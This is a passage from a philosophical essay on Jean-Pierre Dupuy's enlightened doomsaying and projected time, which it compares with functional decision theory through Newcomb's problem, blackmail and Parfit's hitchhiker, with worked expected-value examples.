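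To defend a second kind of rationality, Fourny and colleagues cite the Stanford economist David Kreps. Commenting on a paper of Dupuy's in 2009, Kreps wrote that people behave differently in different situations and that he saw "no reason to privilege one universal model of behavior with the adjective rational." His view helps them against game theorists who call cooperation in the assurance game a mistake, but it also weakens their reply about Mary. If there are several ways of being rational, a Mary who takes the 2 may be rational in one of the other ways, and Peter has to find out which kind of person she is before he trusts her.

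## From Newcomb's problem to the future catastrophe

Peter and Mary can foresee each other's moves because their game is short and each knows what the other wants. A society facing a disaster is much harder to predict. To extend his argument to it, Dupuy replaces the choice between the boxes with a future event, and the prediction with people's expectations about that event. Newcomb's predictor fills the opaque box in view of a choice you have yet to make. Dupuy argues that people likewise act today in view of a future that has yet to happen, and would act differently if a different future lay ahead.

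### The tree and the loop

Dupuy draws occurring time as a decision tree. The tree branches wherever somebody could act in more than one way, and what happens is one path through it. Ordinary prevention fits this picture. When a town builds a dyke and the river stays out, the flood lies on a branch that did not happen. It will always be true that the town could have flooded, which is why the dyke was worth building.

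On this view, a warning is not strictly a prediction. In *Penser les événements extrêmes*, Dupuy (2010) gives the example of Bison Futé, a French service that announces traffic jams on the busiest days to discourage people from driving. If enough of them stay at home and the roads are clear, the service has made no mistake, because it only described what the traffic would be like if nobody changed plans.

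Projected time is a loop with two arrows. Along one, the past causes the future, as it does on anybody's view. Along the other, people expect the future and react to it. As in his answer to the Master Argument, Dupuy takes the future as fixed and any event outside it and the present as impossible. It follows that prevention makes no sense:

1. People have a reason to prevent a disaster only if the disaster is possible.
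2. If they succeed, it never happens.
3. In projected time, what never happens is impossible.
4. So a disaster that people successfully prevent was never possible, and they had no reason to act.

Dupuy accepts this conclusion and says that prudence in projected time can never take the form of prevention. He therefore needs another way for the thought of a disaster to keep it from happening.

Step 3 is a stronger claim than that the future is real. There is only one past, yet Shakespeare might not have written *Hamlet*. Similarly, someone could hold that there is only one future, as definite as the past, and that it contains no flood, but that the town would have flooded without its dyke. On this view, the future is as real as Dupuy wants and prevention is still possible. His explanation of why people ignore warnings does not require step 3.

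Newcomb's problem enters Dupuy's theory through the arrow of expectation. According to *Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum 2005), the past in projected time depends counterfactually on the future, while causes still run forward. Suppose a government builds reservoirs because its scientists foresee a drought in ten years. The reservoirs come first, so the drought does not cause them. But if no drought had been coming, the scientists would not have foreseen one, and the government would not have built the reservoirs. The reservoirs therefore depend on the drought in the same way that the million in Newcomb's problem depends on your choice.

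This is true only if the scientists are good at foreseeing droughts and would also have been right had the weather turned out otherwise. If they announced a drought every year, the government would have built the reservoirs whether or not one was coming. The example is also easy because reservoirs do not prevent droughts. People can prevent most of the disasters that worry Dupuy, and in those cases their reaction changes the event they are reacting to.

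### A future that comes true because people expect it

Dupuy thinks modern societies already live in projected time when they plan. Dupuy and Grinbaum compare three ways of anticipating the future. Forecasting treats a society like a physical system, which is legitimate when the forecast has no effect on the outcome. The scenario method, which grew out of the work of Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel, sets out several possible futures for people to choose among. It treats their decisions as coming from outside the system, so it overlooks that people base their decisions partly on published forecasts. Dupuy and Grinbaum call their own method prophecy, in a secular sense. Their prophet looks for a fixed point, a future that will still come about once people have heard of it and reacted.

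Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, admits that such a prophet is something of a trickster. The prophet pretends to read a destiny that depends on nobody, though he has already allowed for his listeners' reactions. If he has calculated well, events will never contradict him. In a more democratic version, a group or its representatives predict the group's future. The members know that this future depends causally on their actions, but they agree to treat it as a fixed reference point when deciding how to act. Predicting the future and adopting it as a goal are then the same thing.

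Dupuy's best example is French planning as conceived by Pierre Massé, who ran the state planning office in the early 1960s. The economist Roger Guesnerie described its aim as using consultation and research to arrive at an image of the future that was attractive enough for people to want and believable enough for them to act on. A steelmaker who believes that car production will double builds a new mill, and a carmaker who believes that steel will be plentiful builds a new factory. If everyone believes the plan, their investments produce the growth it announced. Dupuy insists that the plan must be believable, since otherwise any utopia would qualify, and an absurdly ambitious plan would fail because nobody would believe it.

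The example shows, uncontroversially, that a public forecast can help to make itself true, but it gives weaker support to projected time. If the steelmaker and the carmaker had both expected stagnation, neither would have invested, and their expectation would also have come true. The planners therefore had at least two self-confirming futures available and picked the better one, which looks like a choice between branches. Dupuy can answer, as with the boxes, that the rejected future became impossible once they had settled on the other. But economists describe the same situation in ordinary time, as one in which expectations have more than one equilibrium, without having to say that the rejected one was impossible. Dupuy also does not compare the plans with how the French economy then performed, so the case is better evidence of what the planners intended than of what they achieved.

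### The warning that refutes itself

A prophet of doom has the opposite problem from a planner, because he announces a future he does not want. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the German philosopher Hans Jonas wrote that people make prophecies of doom to keep them from coming true, and that it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. Dupuy finds the same difficulty in the biblical story of Jonah, who fled rather than foretell the fall of Nineveh. When Jonah finally delivered the prophecy, the inhabitants repented and God spared the city, so the prophecy did not come true.

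Dupuy also likes a version of Noah's story by Günther Anders, another German philosopher, and quotes it at length in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Tired of warning people who do not listen, Noah puts on sackcloth and ashes, as if his wife or a child had died. He tells the crowd that they are the dead and that they died tomorrow. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false." Noah has made the flood believable by speaking of it as if it had already happened, and the carpenter responds by trying to prove him wrong.

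A forecaster who can only say whether or not a catastrophe will happen will be wrong either way. If he predicts it, people act and prevent it, and if he says all is well, they relax and it happens. Neither forecast is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays true once people have reacted to it.

A forecast in the form of a probability can escape this. Suppose that people's precautions grow in proportion to the risk they hear about, so that

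actual risk = 0.9 − 0.8 × announced risk

If the forecaster announces no risk, the actual risk is 0.9. If he announces certain catastrophe, it is 0.1. To be right, he needs a number that is the same on both sides:

*r* = 0.9 − 0.8*r*, so 1.8*r* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.5

If he announces an even chance of catastrophe, people do just enough to make the chance even. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that a public forecast of this kind can be correct even though people react to it. The main condition is that the reaction be continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome. For a single risk, the actual risk is at least 0 when he announces 0 and at most 1 when he announces 1, so if it changes continuously with the announcement, the two must be equal at some point. If people did nothing until the announced risk reached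 0.6 and then all acted at once, cutting the actual risk from 0.9 to 0.1, no announcement would be right.

So the self-refuting warning does not by itself call for a new theory of time. But a correct forecast can leave people in more danger than a false one. The honest forecaster in the example leaves people with a risk of 0.5, while one who falsely announced certain catastrophe would leave them with a risk of 0.1. Nineveh, similarly, was better off with Jonah's false prophecy. A forecaster who cares more about saving lives than about being right therefore has a reason to exaggerate, as long as people believe him.

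Dupuy does not think exaggeration always works. In his 2020 article he criticises the French collapsologists, who study what they see as the approaching collapse of industrial civilisation. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that the collapse was certain by about 2030 and that people could now change its course only slightly. Dupuy says such a claim discourages people from acting and so makes collapse more likely. He cites the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1949 that whoever is certain of war helps to bring it on, and whoever is certain of peace grows careless and drifts into war.

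If Jaspers is right, the announcement of certain catastrophe becomes a fixed point instead of refuting itself, because people who believe it give up and so bring the catastrophe about. The formula above would then hold only up to some level of alarm, beyond which the actual risk would rise again. A doomsayer needs to know where that level lies, which is a question about human behaviour that an analysis of time cannot settle.

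### An accident of small weight

Dupuy takes his own solution from the theory of nuclear deterrence rather than from a calculation like this one. He noticed that a perfectly effective threat would never be carried out, so nobody would have proof that the threatener meant it. He generalises the point to every catastrophe. If the thought of a future catastrophe prevented it completely, there would be no future catastrophe to think about, and nothing to move people to act.

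The future must therefore contain the catastrophe, but only with a small probability. Dupuy inverts Guesnerie's description of planning. People should aim at an image of the future repulsive and believable enough to prompt the actions that would stop it from coming true, "barring an accident". He gives the accident a probability of ε. His solution is that because there is a probability ε that deterrence will fail, it succeeds with probability 1 − ε.

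In occurring time this would be a tautology, since failing with probability ε is the same as succeeding with probability 1 − ε. Dupuy says it is not a tautology in projected time, because it is false when ε is zero. With ε at one in a hundred, deterrence works 99 times in 100, and with ε at one in a million it works almost always. But at zero it stops working, because the future no longer contains a catastrophe to frighten anyone. Dupuy calls this a discontinuity and takes it as a sign that the future is partly indeterminate, as in quantum physics.

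An ordinary model of risk gives the same result. Suppose that

actual risk = 0.9 / (1 + *k* × announced risk)

where *k* measures how strongly people react. If *k* is 100, an announced risk of one in a hundred is enough to halve the danger, and the self-consistent forecast is 0.09. If *k* is 10,000, an announced risk of one in ten thousand is enough to halve it, and the self-consistent forecast is a little over 0.009. The more readily people take alarm, the closer the forecast comes to zero. It never gets there, because people who hear that there is no danger go back to running a risk of 0.9.

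So a forecast of zero risk always makes itself false, while forecasts arbitrarily close to zero can be right. This is Dupuy's discontinuity, and it doesn't require a loop in time. Vaccination against a rare disease is similar. Parents vaccinate because the disease still appears occasionally, and if they came to believe it could never return, many would stop vaccinating and the disease would return.

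In the model, ε can be small only if people react very strongly to a very small announced risk. Yet by Dupuy's own diagnosis, they ignore even disasters that experts regard as nearly inevitable. He would need to explain why the same people would act decisively on a danger of weight ε.

Dupuy might reply that ε is not an ordinary risk. He says that the fixed point is a superposition of the catastrophe and its absence, not a pair of branches of which one will turn out to be real. The accident is already part of the future, like a slip of the pen in a finished text. In the 2020 article he adds that no probability can apply to it, because probabilities concern alternatives joined by "or", while a necessary future joins its parts by "and". He wants the two states together because the occurrence of the catastrophe is meant to frighten people and its non-occurrence to leave them hope.

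Dupuy illustrates the idea with a near miss. His daughter flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before the same Air France flight disappeared into the sea. Had she taken it a year earlier, he would have felt nothing special, although she would have landed just as safely. He thinks an image of catastrophe can likewise be present in a history where no catastrophe occurs. He also cites Philip K. Dick's story *Minority Report*, in which three seers foretell crimes and may disagree, leaving a dissenting opinion on record beside the majority's. For Dupuy, a good prophecy would announce safety with the disaster visible in it like a watermark.

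These descriptions capture how fear works, but they do not show that the future contains two incompatible events. A near miss is a past event with a vivid alternative, and the fright it causes is a fact about the person who looks back on it. Superposition in quantum physics has measurable effects, because the two states can interfere and so change how often each result occurs. Dupuy names no comparable effect of a catastrophe superposed on its absence, and in 2020 he says he does not want to press the analogy. If ε cannot be a probability, his claim that deterrence succeeds with probability 1 − ε loses its meaning. If ε is a probability, the future has two possible outcomes with different chances, which returns Dupuy to occurring time.

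### A procedure for nanotechnology

Dupuy and Grinbaum tried to turn the idea into something researchers and governments could do. They chose nanotechnology because some of its advocates hoped to build systems that organise themselves and become more complex without an engineer's control. The mathematician John von Neumann had foreseen such machines in 1948 and expected their builders to be as helpless before them as people are before complicated natural phenomena. Dupuy and Grinbaum thought the usual tools would not help, because there are no past frequencies from which to estimate the risk of something that has never happened.

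Dupuy and Grinbaum also thought that people without such information tend to do nothing. Their evidence is the choice between two urns that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One holds ten red balls and ten black ones, and the other holds twenty balls in unknown proportions. People may bet on either colour, so the unknown urn is at least as good a bet, but most prefer the known one. Dupuy and Grinbaum infer that people who dislike the unknown this much will avoid deciding about an unprecedented event whenever they are free to. This step is a conjecture, because subjects in the experiment could not refuse to bet.

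Under their method, ongoing normative assessment, people should use research and public debate to form the kind of attractive and believable image that Guesnerie described, and at every moment also form its catastrophic opposite. The catastrophe keeps a "vanishing, but non-zero weight", and people should live with it as if it were inevitable, which is the condition for its not occurring. Dupuy and Grinbaum say that this weight is not an objective probability and has nothing to do with how often such events happen.

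The assessment is ongoing because each forecast changes the society it describes and so goes out of date. It is normative because people will also revise their moral standards as they learn what their technology has done. Dupuy and Grinbaum compare humanity to a driver who has drunk too much and brakes late on a wet road. Others will judge him far more harshly if a child was on the crossing, although he could not have known.

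The instruction to keep revising is the most practical part, and the first formula above shows its use and its limits. A forecaster who starts by announcing no risk finds an actual risk of 0.9 and announces that. People become frightened, and the risk falls to 0.18. He announces 0.18, they relax, and it rises to about 0.76. The next figures are 0.30 and 0.66, and the swings shrink until he reaches 0.5. But if people react more sharply, so that actual risk = 1 − announced risk, his announcements alternate between 0 and 1 forever, although 0.5 would still be correct. He can revise in this way only if he can measure the actual risk each time, which Dupuy and Grinbaum say nobody can do for a unique event.

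Dupuy and Grinbaum's example of the method in use is a statement by Sir John Stevens, then head of the Metropolitan Police. In March 2004 he said that some terrorist attack on London would inevitably get through, and that his job was to make sure it did not. This is a sensible attitude for a police chief, but he could have reached it without the theory. Events could not have shown he was wrong, because the bombings that killed 52 people in London in July 2005 fit the inevitable accident, and a quiet year would have fitted successful deterrence. They do not say which nanotechnology research a laboratory using their method should stop, or when.

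### Who predicts, and who chooses

For the reasoning about the boxes to apply to catastrophes, something has to play the part of the predictor and something the part of the chooser. Dupuy's cases supply them to different degrees:

| | Newcomb's problem | French planning | A catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who predicts | A being separate from the chooser | Planners and those they consult | Scientists, or humanity itself |
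| What they predict | One person's choice | The growth of an economy | The combined result of billions of choices |
| Who hears the prediction | Nobody, until the choice is made | Everybody | Everybody |
| Effect on the predicted event | None | Helps to bring it about | Helps to stop it |

The predictor in Newcomb's problem keeps its prediction secret. The chooser cannot react to it, so no fixed point is needed and any choice can be predicted correctly. Dupuy's planners and prophets announce their predictions, so people can react to them, which creates the problem he needs ε to solve. His solution therefore owes little to Newcomb's problem.

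Reliability is a greater obstacle. The case for one-boxing is strongest with an essential predictor, who knows what people will choose. Climate scientists know a good deal about the atmosphere, but they are weakest at predicting those choices. In *Enlightened Doomsaying*, Dupuy reports an expected warming of between two and six degrees Celsius by the end of the century, and says that half of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what people will do about emissions.

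Dupuy and Grinbaum give a reason why no human forecaster could do better. They cite a theorem, which they attribute to Breuer, that an observer inside a system can never have complete information about the system's state. They conclude that a society cannot predict its own future with certainty. If so, humanity cannot be an essential predictor of itself. An imperfect forecaster might still support some backward counterfactuals, as a good weather service does, but Dupuy would then need to say how much weight to give them, as he would for an imperfect predictor in Newcomb's problem.

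The chooser is as hard to identify as the predictor. Dupuy speaks of humanity as a collective subject that has chosen its technological path, though in *Enlightened Doomsaying* he says more carefully that it is emerging as a "quasi-subject", becoming aware that its destiny is self-destruction. In Newcomb's problem, you can say that if you had chosen differently, the predictor would have foreseen it, but no single person can say that if she had chosen differently, humanity would have taken another path. The people of a country can sometimes say this about their country, when they have a government that decides and most of them obey it. Massé's planners had such a government behind them, but humanity as a whole does not have one.

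*Diabolical Diagramming* raises this objection to Dupuy's call for coordination. Shores argues that people would all have to share one image of the future, including those who profit from fossil fuels and may expect to escape the consequences. He repeats the writer Douglas Rushkoff's account of speaking to five wealthy men who had invited him to discuss technology but spent an hour on how to control their guards after society collapsed. If such people must agree before anything can happen, Shores says, everyone else may become discouraged. Dupuy has conceded that enlightened doomsaying is not a blueprint for political action. According to Shores, Benoît Pelopidas complained in 2008 that Dupuy never tries to turn it into one, and that readers may simply rely on luck.

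Shores prefers to keep the branching future and tell the weaker parties that nothing is settled, so that a well-aimed disruption, such as a road blockade, might spread. He assumes that such actions spread but gives no evidence. Still, his objection is sound, and it applies to more than motivation. Without coordination, there is no single choice for a forecast to depend on, so the backward counterfactual is false whether or not anyone is discouraged.

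If people can coordinate, it is unclear what the counterfactual adds. If a world government could cut emissions, the cuts would cause less warming, so causal decision theory would recommend them whenever the benefit exceeded the cost, and one-boxers and two-boxers would agree. The two camps can disagree when an act has a tiny causal effect, as with one driver's trip across town, but that driver's choice has no counterfactual link to everyone else's.

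### Whether doom should be certain

Enlightened doomsaying is often summed up as the advice to regard the catastrophe as certain. Simmons's *Reasoning the Disaster* (2016) explains it as an exercise in which people accept the catastrophe as their fate, imagine themselves living after it, ask what they could have done to avoid it, and then do that now. The exercise is clear and usable, but it works in occurring time, because someone who thinks "if we had acted, this would not have happened" is again assuming that the past had more than one possible future. Simmons does not remark on this.

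Dupuy has since rejected the summary. In 2020 he called it absurd to say that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they regard it as certain, and complained that collapsologists had attributed the idea to him. He says they confuse certainty with necessity. The two do differ, since certainty concerns what people know and necessity concerns what must happen. But his 2002 book has the subtitle "when the impossible is certain", and with Grinbaum he told people to treat the damage as if it were inevitable, so readers who take him to mean "certain" are not far wrong.

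Shores gives the most careful reconstruction of Dupuy's view. In it, people look ahead to a moment after the catastrophe and say today that by then it will necessarily have happened. If that moment arrives without a catastrophe, the statement becomes false from then on, but it was true when they made it. According to Shores, Dupuy rejects the simpler view that a catastrophe will come at some unknown date and that people can put it off by staying vigilant, because a fated catastrophe that people avoid is a contradiction and because belief in fate may lead them to give up.

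This makes the doomsayer's warning both true and ineffective as a forecast. It might not frighten anyone who understands the theory, since they would know that the warning may stop having been true. Shores also asks whether people must make a new loop each time the date passes, and whether the list of expired warnings would itself be a record of branching time.

His best question is why people could not take a good future as their fixed point, as the French planners did. They could announce that there will be no catastrophe because everyone will work to avoid it. In his 2020 answer, Dupuy comes close to accepting this, recommending a prophecy of happiness with the disaster only as its watermark. He keeps the disaster in the picture because he thinks that people who feel safe stop making the effort. If he is right, the announcement would refute itself, but a society that had made the effort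 a habit or a law might not need the threat.

Other readers doubt that certainty is discouraging. Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, argues that the prospect of catastrophe motivates people who already recognise a duty to act, provided they see the catastrophe as inevitable and already under way but its outcome as still uncertain. His example is the French philosopher Simone Weil, who predicted in 1934 that modern society would collapse and worked until her death on what should replace it. One exceptional person's example cannot show how most people would react, though Dupuy has no better evidence for the opposite view. Gillouard also gives the warning a different purpose. Weil was not trying to make her prediction false, so the paradox of the self-refuting prophecy does not arise for her.

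The English edition of Dupuy's book has had a friendlier reception. In *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, a 2025 review in *KULT_online*, Childs finds little to criticise except that some explanations could be clearer. Childs would also have liked Dupuy to examine the differences between natural, human-caused and hybrid catastrophes. The distinction matters more to the theory than Childs's mild tone suggests, because the loop exists only where people's reactions change whether the event occurs. Forecasting an earthquake does not change when it happens, but forecasting the number of deaths can make that forecast false if people act on it. Floods made worse by warming are an intermediate case, since people can still affect later floods but can only prepare for next week's.

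## Functional decision theory and Dupuy's reasoning compared

Dupuy's case for one-boxing requires an essential predictor, one that would have been right whichever choice you made. It is hard to know that a person faces such a predictor, but much easier to know that a computer program does, because anyone with the program's code and inputs can run a copy and see what it chooses. Hoang (2020) notes in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* that a predictor who knows a player's decision process and all its inputs can simulate her.

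This is why AI safety researchers took up Newcomb's problem. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) observe that programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. Programmers who decide how to treat an AI system by predicting its behaviour put it in the position of the person facing the boxes. A system may also have to deal with copies of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two perfect psychological twins in separate rooms who must each cooperate or defect. Each gets a million dollars if both cooperate and 1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. Two causal reasoners would both defect, since neither can affect the other's choice, and would get 1,000 dollars each.

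Dupuy's collaborator Fourny became interested in machines through game theory. He expects people to delegate more decisions to software, and he thinks that machines that know one another's code fit the assumption of perfect prediction better than people do. He suggests that such machines could reach outcomes better for all of them than those of standard game theory.

### From timeless to functional decision theory

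Nozick had asked one-boxers why they ignore the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem but follow it when a harmless act is only a sign of a harmful inherited gene. *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers by imagining a causal reasoner who can bind himself in advance. Before the predictor examined him, he would bind himself to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to put in the million. He would not bind himself to give up the harmless act, because that would not change his genes. The two problems therefore differ even for a causal reasoner, although he can still say that the difference disappears once the predictor has filled the boxes.

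Yudkowsky argues that the choice and the prediction come from the same computation, so the chooser should decide as if she were determining that computation's result wherever it runs, including in the predictor's model of her. He presented this as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality.

Wei Dai had proposed a related idea, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. UDT ranks policies, which are complete rules for what to do after each possible observation. The chooser picks the policy that looked best before she observed anything and keeps to it afterwards. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) quotes the MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who define UDT as telling the agent to "do whatever would have seemed wisest before".

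Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave this family of ideas its present name, functional decision theory (FDT), in 2017. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. Schwarz (2018) later set out his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The theory reached an academic audience when *The Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares (2020), *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

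The 2017 paper cites neither Dupuy nor Fourny. Fourny's paper on simultaneous games, from the same year, opens with a summary that compares his approach with CDT and EDT and names about a dozen related ideas, but not timeless or functional decision theory. Nothing in these papers suggests that either group influenced the other, although Yudkowsky and Fourny both set out to extend Hofstadter's work.

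### Choosing what a function returns

A function takes inputs and returns an output, as addition takes 6,288 and 1,048 and returns 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a person's way of deciding as a function that takes her beliefs and goals and returns an act. Someone who follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of this function would be best, given everything that depends on that output.

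The formula differs from the causal one in two places:

CDT: choose the *a* with the highest E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

FDT: choose the *a* with the highest E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

E is the expected value and V the payoff. *P* stands for the chooser's beliefs, *x* for what she has observed, and *G* for a diagram of which things depend on which. The *do* operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable in the diagram to a chosen value and recalculates only what depends on it. A causal reasoner sets the variable for her physical act, while an FDT reasoner sets the variable for what her decision function returns from *P*, *G* and *x*. The causal reasoner also takes her observation as given (Obs = *x*), whereas the FDT reasoner uses it only to select which output to set. In Newcomb's problem the chooser has seen nothing relevant, so the only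 difference that matters is which variable each reasoner sets.

With a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, the FDT calculation runs as follows:

1. The chooser draws one arrow from the function's output to her act and another from the output to the prediction, because the predictor has modelled the same function.
2. She sets the output to "one box". She then takes one box, and the million is there with probability 0.99.
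3. The expected value is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000 dollars.
4. She sets the output to "both boxes". She then takes both, and the million is there with probability 0.01.
5. The expected value is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars.
6. The first number is larger, so the function returns "one box".

A causal reasoner's diagram has no arrow from his act to the prediction, so changing the act does not change the chance of the million, and he takes both boxes. FDT gives the same figures as EDT, but EDT counts every correlation, while FDT counts only those that run through the function or through ordinary causes.

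The FDT reasoner does not change her mind once she knows that she will take one box, even though she is then 99 per cent sure that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that to imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine her function returning "both boxes", and then the predictor would probably have foreseen it. They stress that she does not believe in any signal from the future to the past.

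### What connects the prediction to the choice

Like FDT, Dupuy makes the prediction depend on a choice that does not cause it. Carlsmith (2021) states this shared intuition clearly in *Can you control the past?* He imagines that you are a deterministic AI system and that an exact copy of you is far away in an identical simulated room. If you want certain words to appear on your copy's whiteboard, you need only write them on your own. Nothing travels between the rooms, yet you cannot make the two boards differ. Carlsmith concludes that you can control events you do not cause, and that CDT is therefore wrong.

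He is much less sure what should replace it. His intuitions shift towards taking both boxes when the predictor is a long-dead great-grandfather who was right about 80 per cent of the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why the two whiteboards match by comparing the chooser and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which show the same sum because both add correctly. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on that function's output. Two calculators that both happen to be pink are not related in this way by their color, because painting one green would not change the other.

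Dupuy has no such mechanism. He and his colleagues stipulate that the prediction would have been correct whichever choice you made. This leaves him with a weaker answer to Lewis, who holds that in the nearest world where you choose differently, only a few of your neurons fire differently just before you choose. Dupuy has to say that a mismatch between choice and prediction is impossible. An FDT reasoner can say that Lewis is imagining a malfunction, like a calculator that shows 3,159 although 6,288 and 1,048 still add up to 7,336. Someone deliberating is trying to find out where her reasoning leads, not whether she will malfunction, and the predictor has modelled that reasoning.

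The explanation also has a drawback, because a predictor need not model anybody's reasoning. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English both, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. Such a predictor may do better than chance without running anything like your decision function, so FDT would apparently recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill, a philosopher, thinks this undermines the theory, since its supporters wanted to vindicate one-boxing. Demski suggested to him that they could accept two-boxing in this case. That seems right to me, since taking one box would not change an Englishman's nationality. Dupuy can give the same answer more easily, because he never claimed that one-boxing is right when the predictor is not essential.

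The table compares the two theories, taking Dupuy's as the counterfactual test that his account of Newcomb's problem implies.

| | Dupuy's counterfactual | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor runs an exact copy of you | One box | One box |
| The predictor models your reasoning and is right 60 times in 100 | No answer without further probabilities | One box |
| An infallible God knows your choice without calculating it | One box | Unclear |
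| The predictor looks only at your nationality | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Fisher's smoker | Smoke | Smoke |
| A Calvinist, if the elect cannot fail to work and nobody else can | Work | Party |

FDT handles fallible predictors better than Dupuy's reasoning, which has no weaker kind of dependence for such cases. If the predictor's model is right 60 times in 100, taking one box has an expected value of 600,000 dollars and taking both has an expected value of 401,000, so FDT's answer is one box. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence but does not remove it, just as a calculator that occasionally fails is still good evidence of what another will show.

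Knowing the predictor's accuracy is not enough, though. Hoang analyses a predictor who estimates the probability that the player will take one box and puts in the reward with that probability. If she thinks the predictor knows no more than she does about how she decides, she can work out his estimate herself. She then learns nothing new about the box from her choice, and she should take both. If she thinks he knows far more, she should take one. Hoang uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so this is a result about evidence, but it raises a question for FDT too, because a chooser has to know how a predictor gets his results before she can draw the diagram.

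Under both theories, the smoker should smoke. Dupuy's reason is that a carrier of the gene who abstained would still have been a carrier. Yudkowsky and Soares's reason is that the gene does not compute her decision, so her diagram has no arrow from the function's output to the cancer. They also think the example is "badly confused". If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke and smoking could not be correlated with the gene, so the example requires the evidential reasoner to live among people who decide differently from her without knowing it.

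The two theories differ on whether a Calvinist should work hard or live pleasantly. Dupuy's counterfactual gives him a reason to work if grace infallibly produces hard work. Even then, FDT appears to recommend a pleasant life, because God's decree is not a calculation of how the man will reason. FDT would recommend work if God had chosen the elect by foreseeing their decisions, but Calvin denied this.

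FDT also helps with Dupuy's driver, who wondered whether leaving her car at home gave her a reason to count on others. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who can each pay 1,000 dollars to vote and who each receive a million if all ten vote. If they all know that everybody follows FDT, each votes, because the same reasoning settles all ten decisions. The driver could likewise count on those who reason as she does, without supposing that every other motorist would have done the same. But real drivers leave their cars at home for many reasons, so this group may be very small.

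### A policy or a single timeline

FDT and Dupuy's reasoning both recommend keeping a promise to pay a rescuer. In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay 1,000 dollars on arrival. The driver cannot make her pay but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether she is lying. The problem has the same structure as Peter and Mary's assurance game. CDT and EDT both advise her to keep the money once she is safe, so a driver who detects that she won't pay leaves her in the desert. An FDT reasoner pays, and so does a player in the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium (PPE), who regards cheating as impossible because the driver would have foreseen it.

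Functional decision theory (FDT) and Dupuy's reasoning differ on threats. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim pays her $1,000. She can predict the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees payment. A victim who follows FDT refuses to pay, because he compares the two possible outputs of his decision function. If it returns "pay", he is blackmailed and loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer foresees this and leaves him alone.

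Under the PPE, the victim pays. If the players foresaw a refusal, the blackmailer would not start the program, so the refusal could never take place and the players rule it out. The remaining outcomes are that the blackmailer leaves her alone or that she pays, and the blackmailer prefers payment. Refusal, the victim's best defence, is therefore contradictory under the PPE, as Mary's resistance was in the robbery.

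Both theories use the fact that a foreseen refusal would prevent the threat. A PPE player asks which single course of events could still happen if it were foreseen. This rules out any course that contains a resisted threat. An FDT reasoner asks which rule for responding to threats would serve her best, including in situations that her rule keeps from arising. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses a whole policy, as UDT does, but write about single acts for simplicity.

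Unlike the PPE, a policy also specifies what to do when somebody makes a mistake. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment with probability *e*. Refusing costs the victim *e* × 1,000,000 dollars on average and paying costs 1,000, so she should refuse if *e* is below one in a thousand and pay if it is above. Below that threshold, she refuses even when the letter has arrived and the secret is about to come out.

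### Whether the other choice was ever possible

Dupuy holds that once an event has happened, it was always necessary, and that whatever never happens is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion without a theory of time. A given function returns a given output from given inputs by logical necessity. If it returns "one box", it could not have returned "both boxes", just as 6,288 and 1,048 could not have had a different sum. The FDT reasoner therefore has to compare what follows from the actual output with what would follow from a logically impossible one.

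Schwarz objects most strongly to FDT's use of impossible suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept that anything follows once they have derived a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Schwarz adds that nobody has a good account of how probabilities should change under an impossible supposition. It is also unclear how much else should change, such as whether a function that returned something different in this problem would still return the same thing in others.

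Yudkowsky and Soares concede that working out such dependences is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and that they must be given the diagram. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that people can think about how others would have predicted them. This reply is fair as long as the chooser does not yet know what her function returns, but it helps less when she is nearly certain, as the one-boxer is in the last step of the calculation above.

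They also reply that causal reasoners are in the same position, because a deterministic agent can take only one act and has to imagine the others. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) rejects the comparison. A causal reasoner holds fixed only what does not depend causally on her act, and never has to imagine that the world's initial conditions made her do one thing while she did another. She can also imagine a possible world in which her brain reached the other conclusion.

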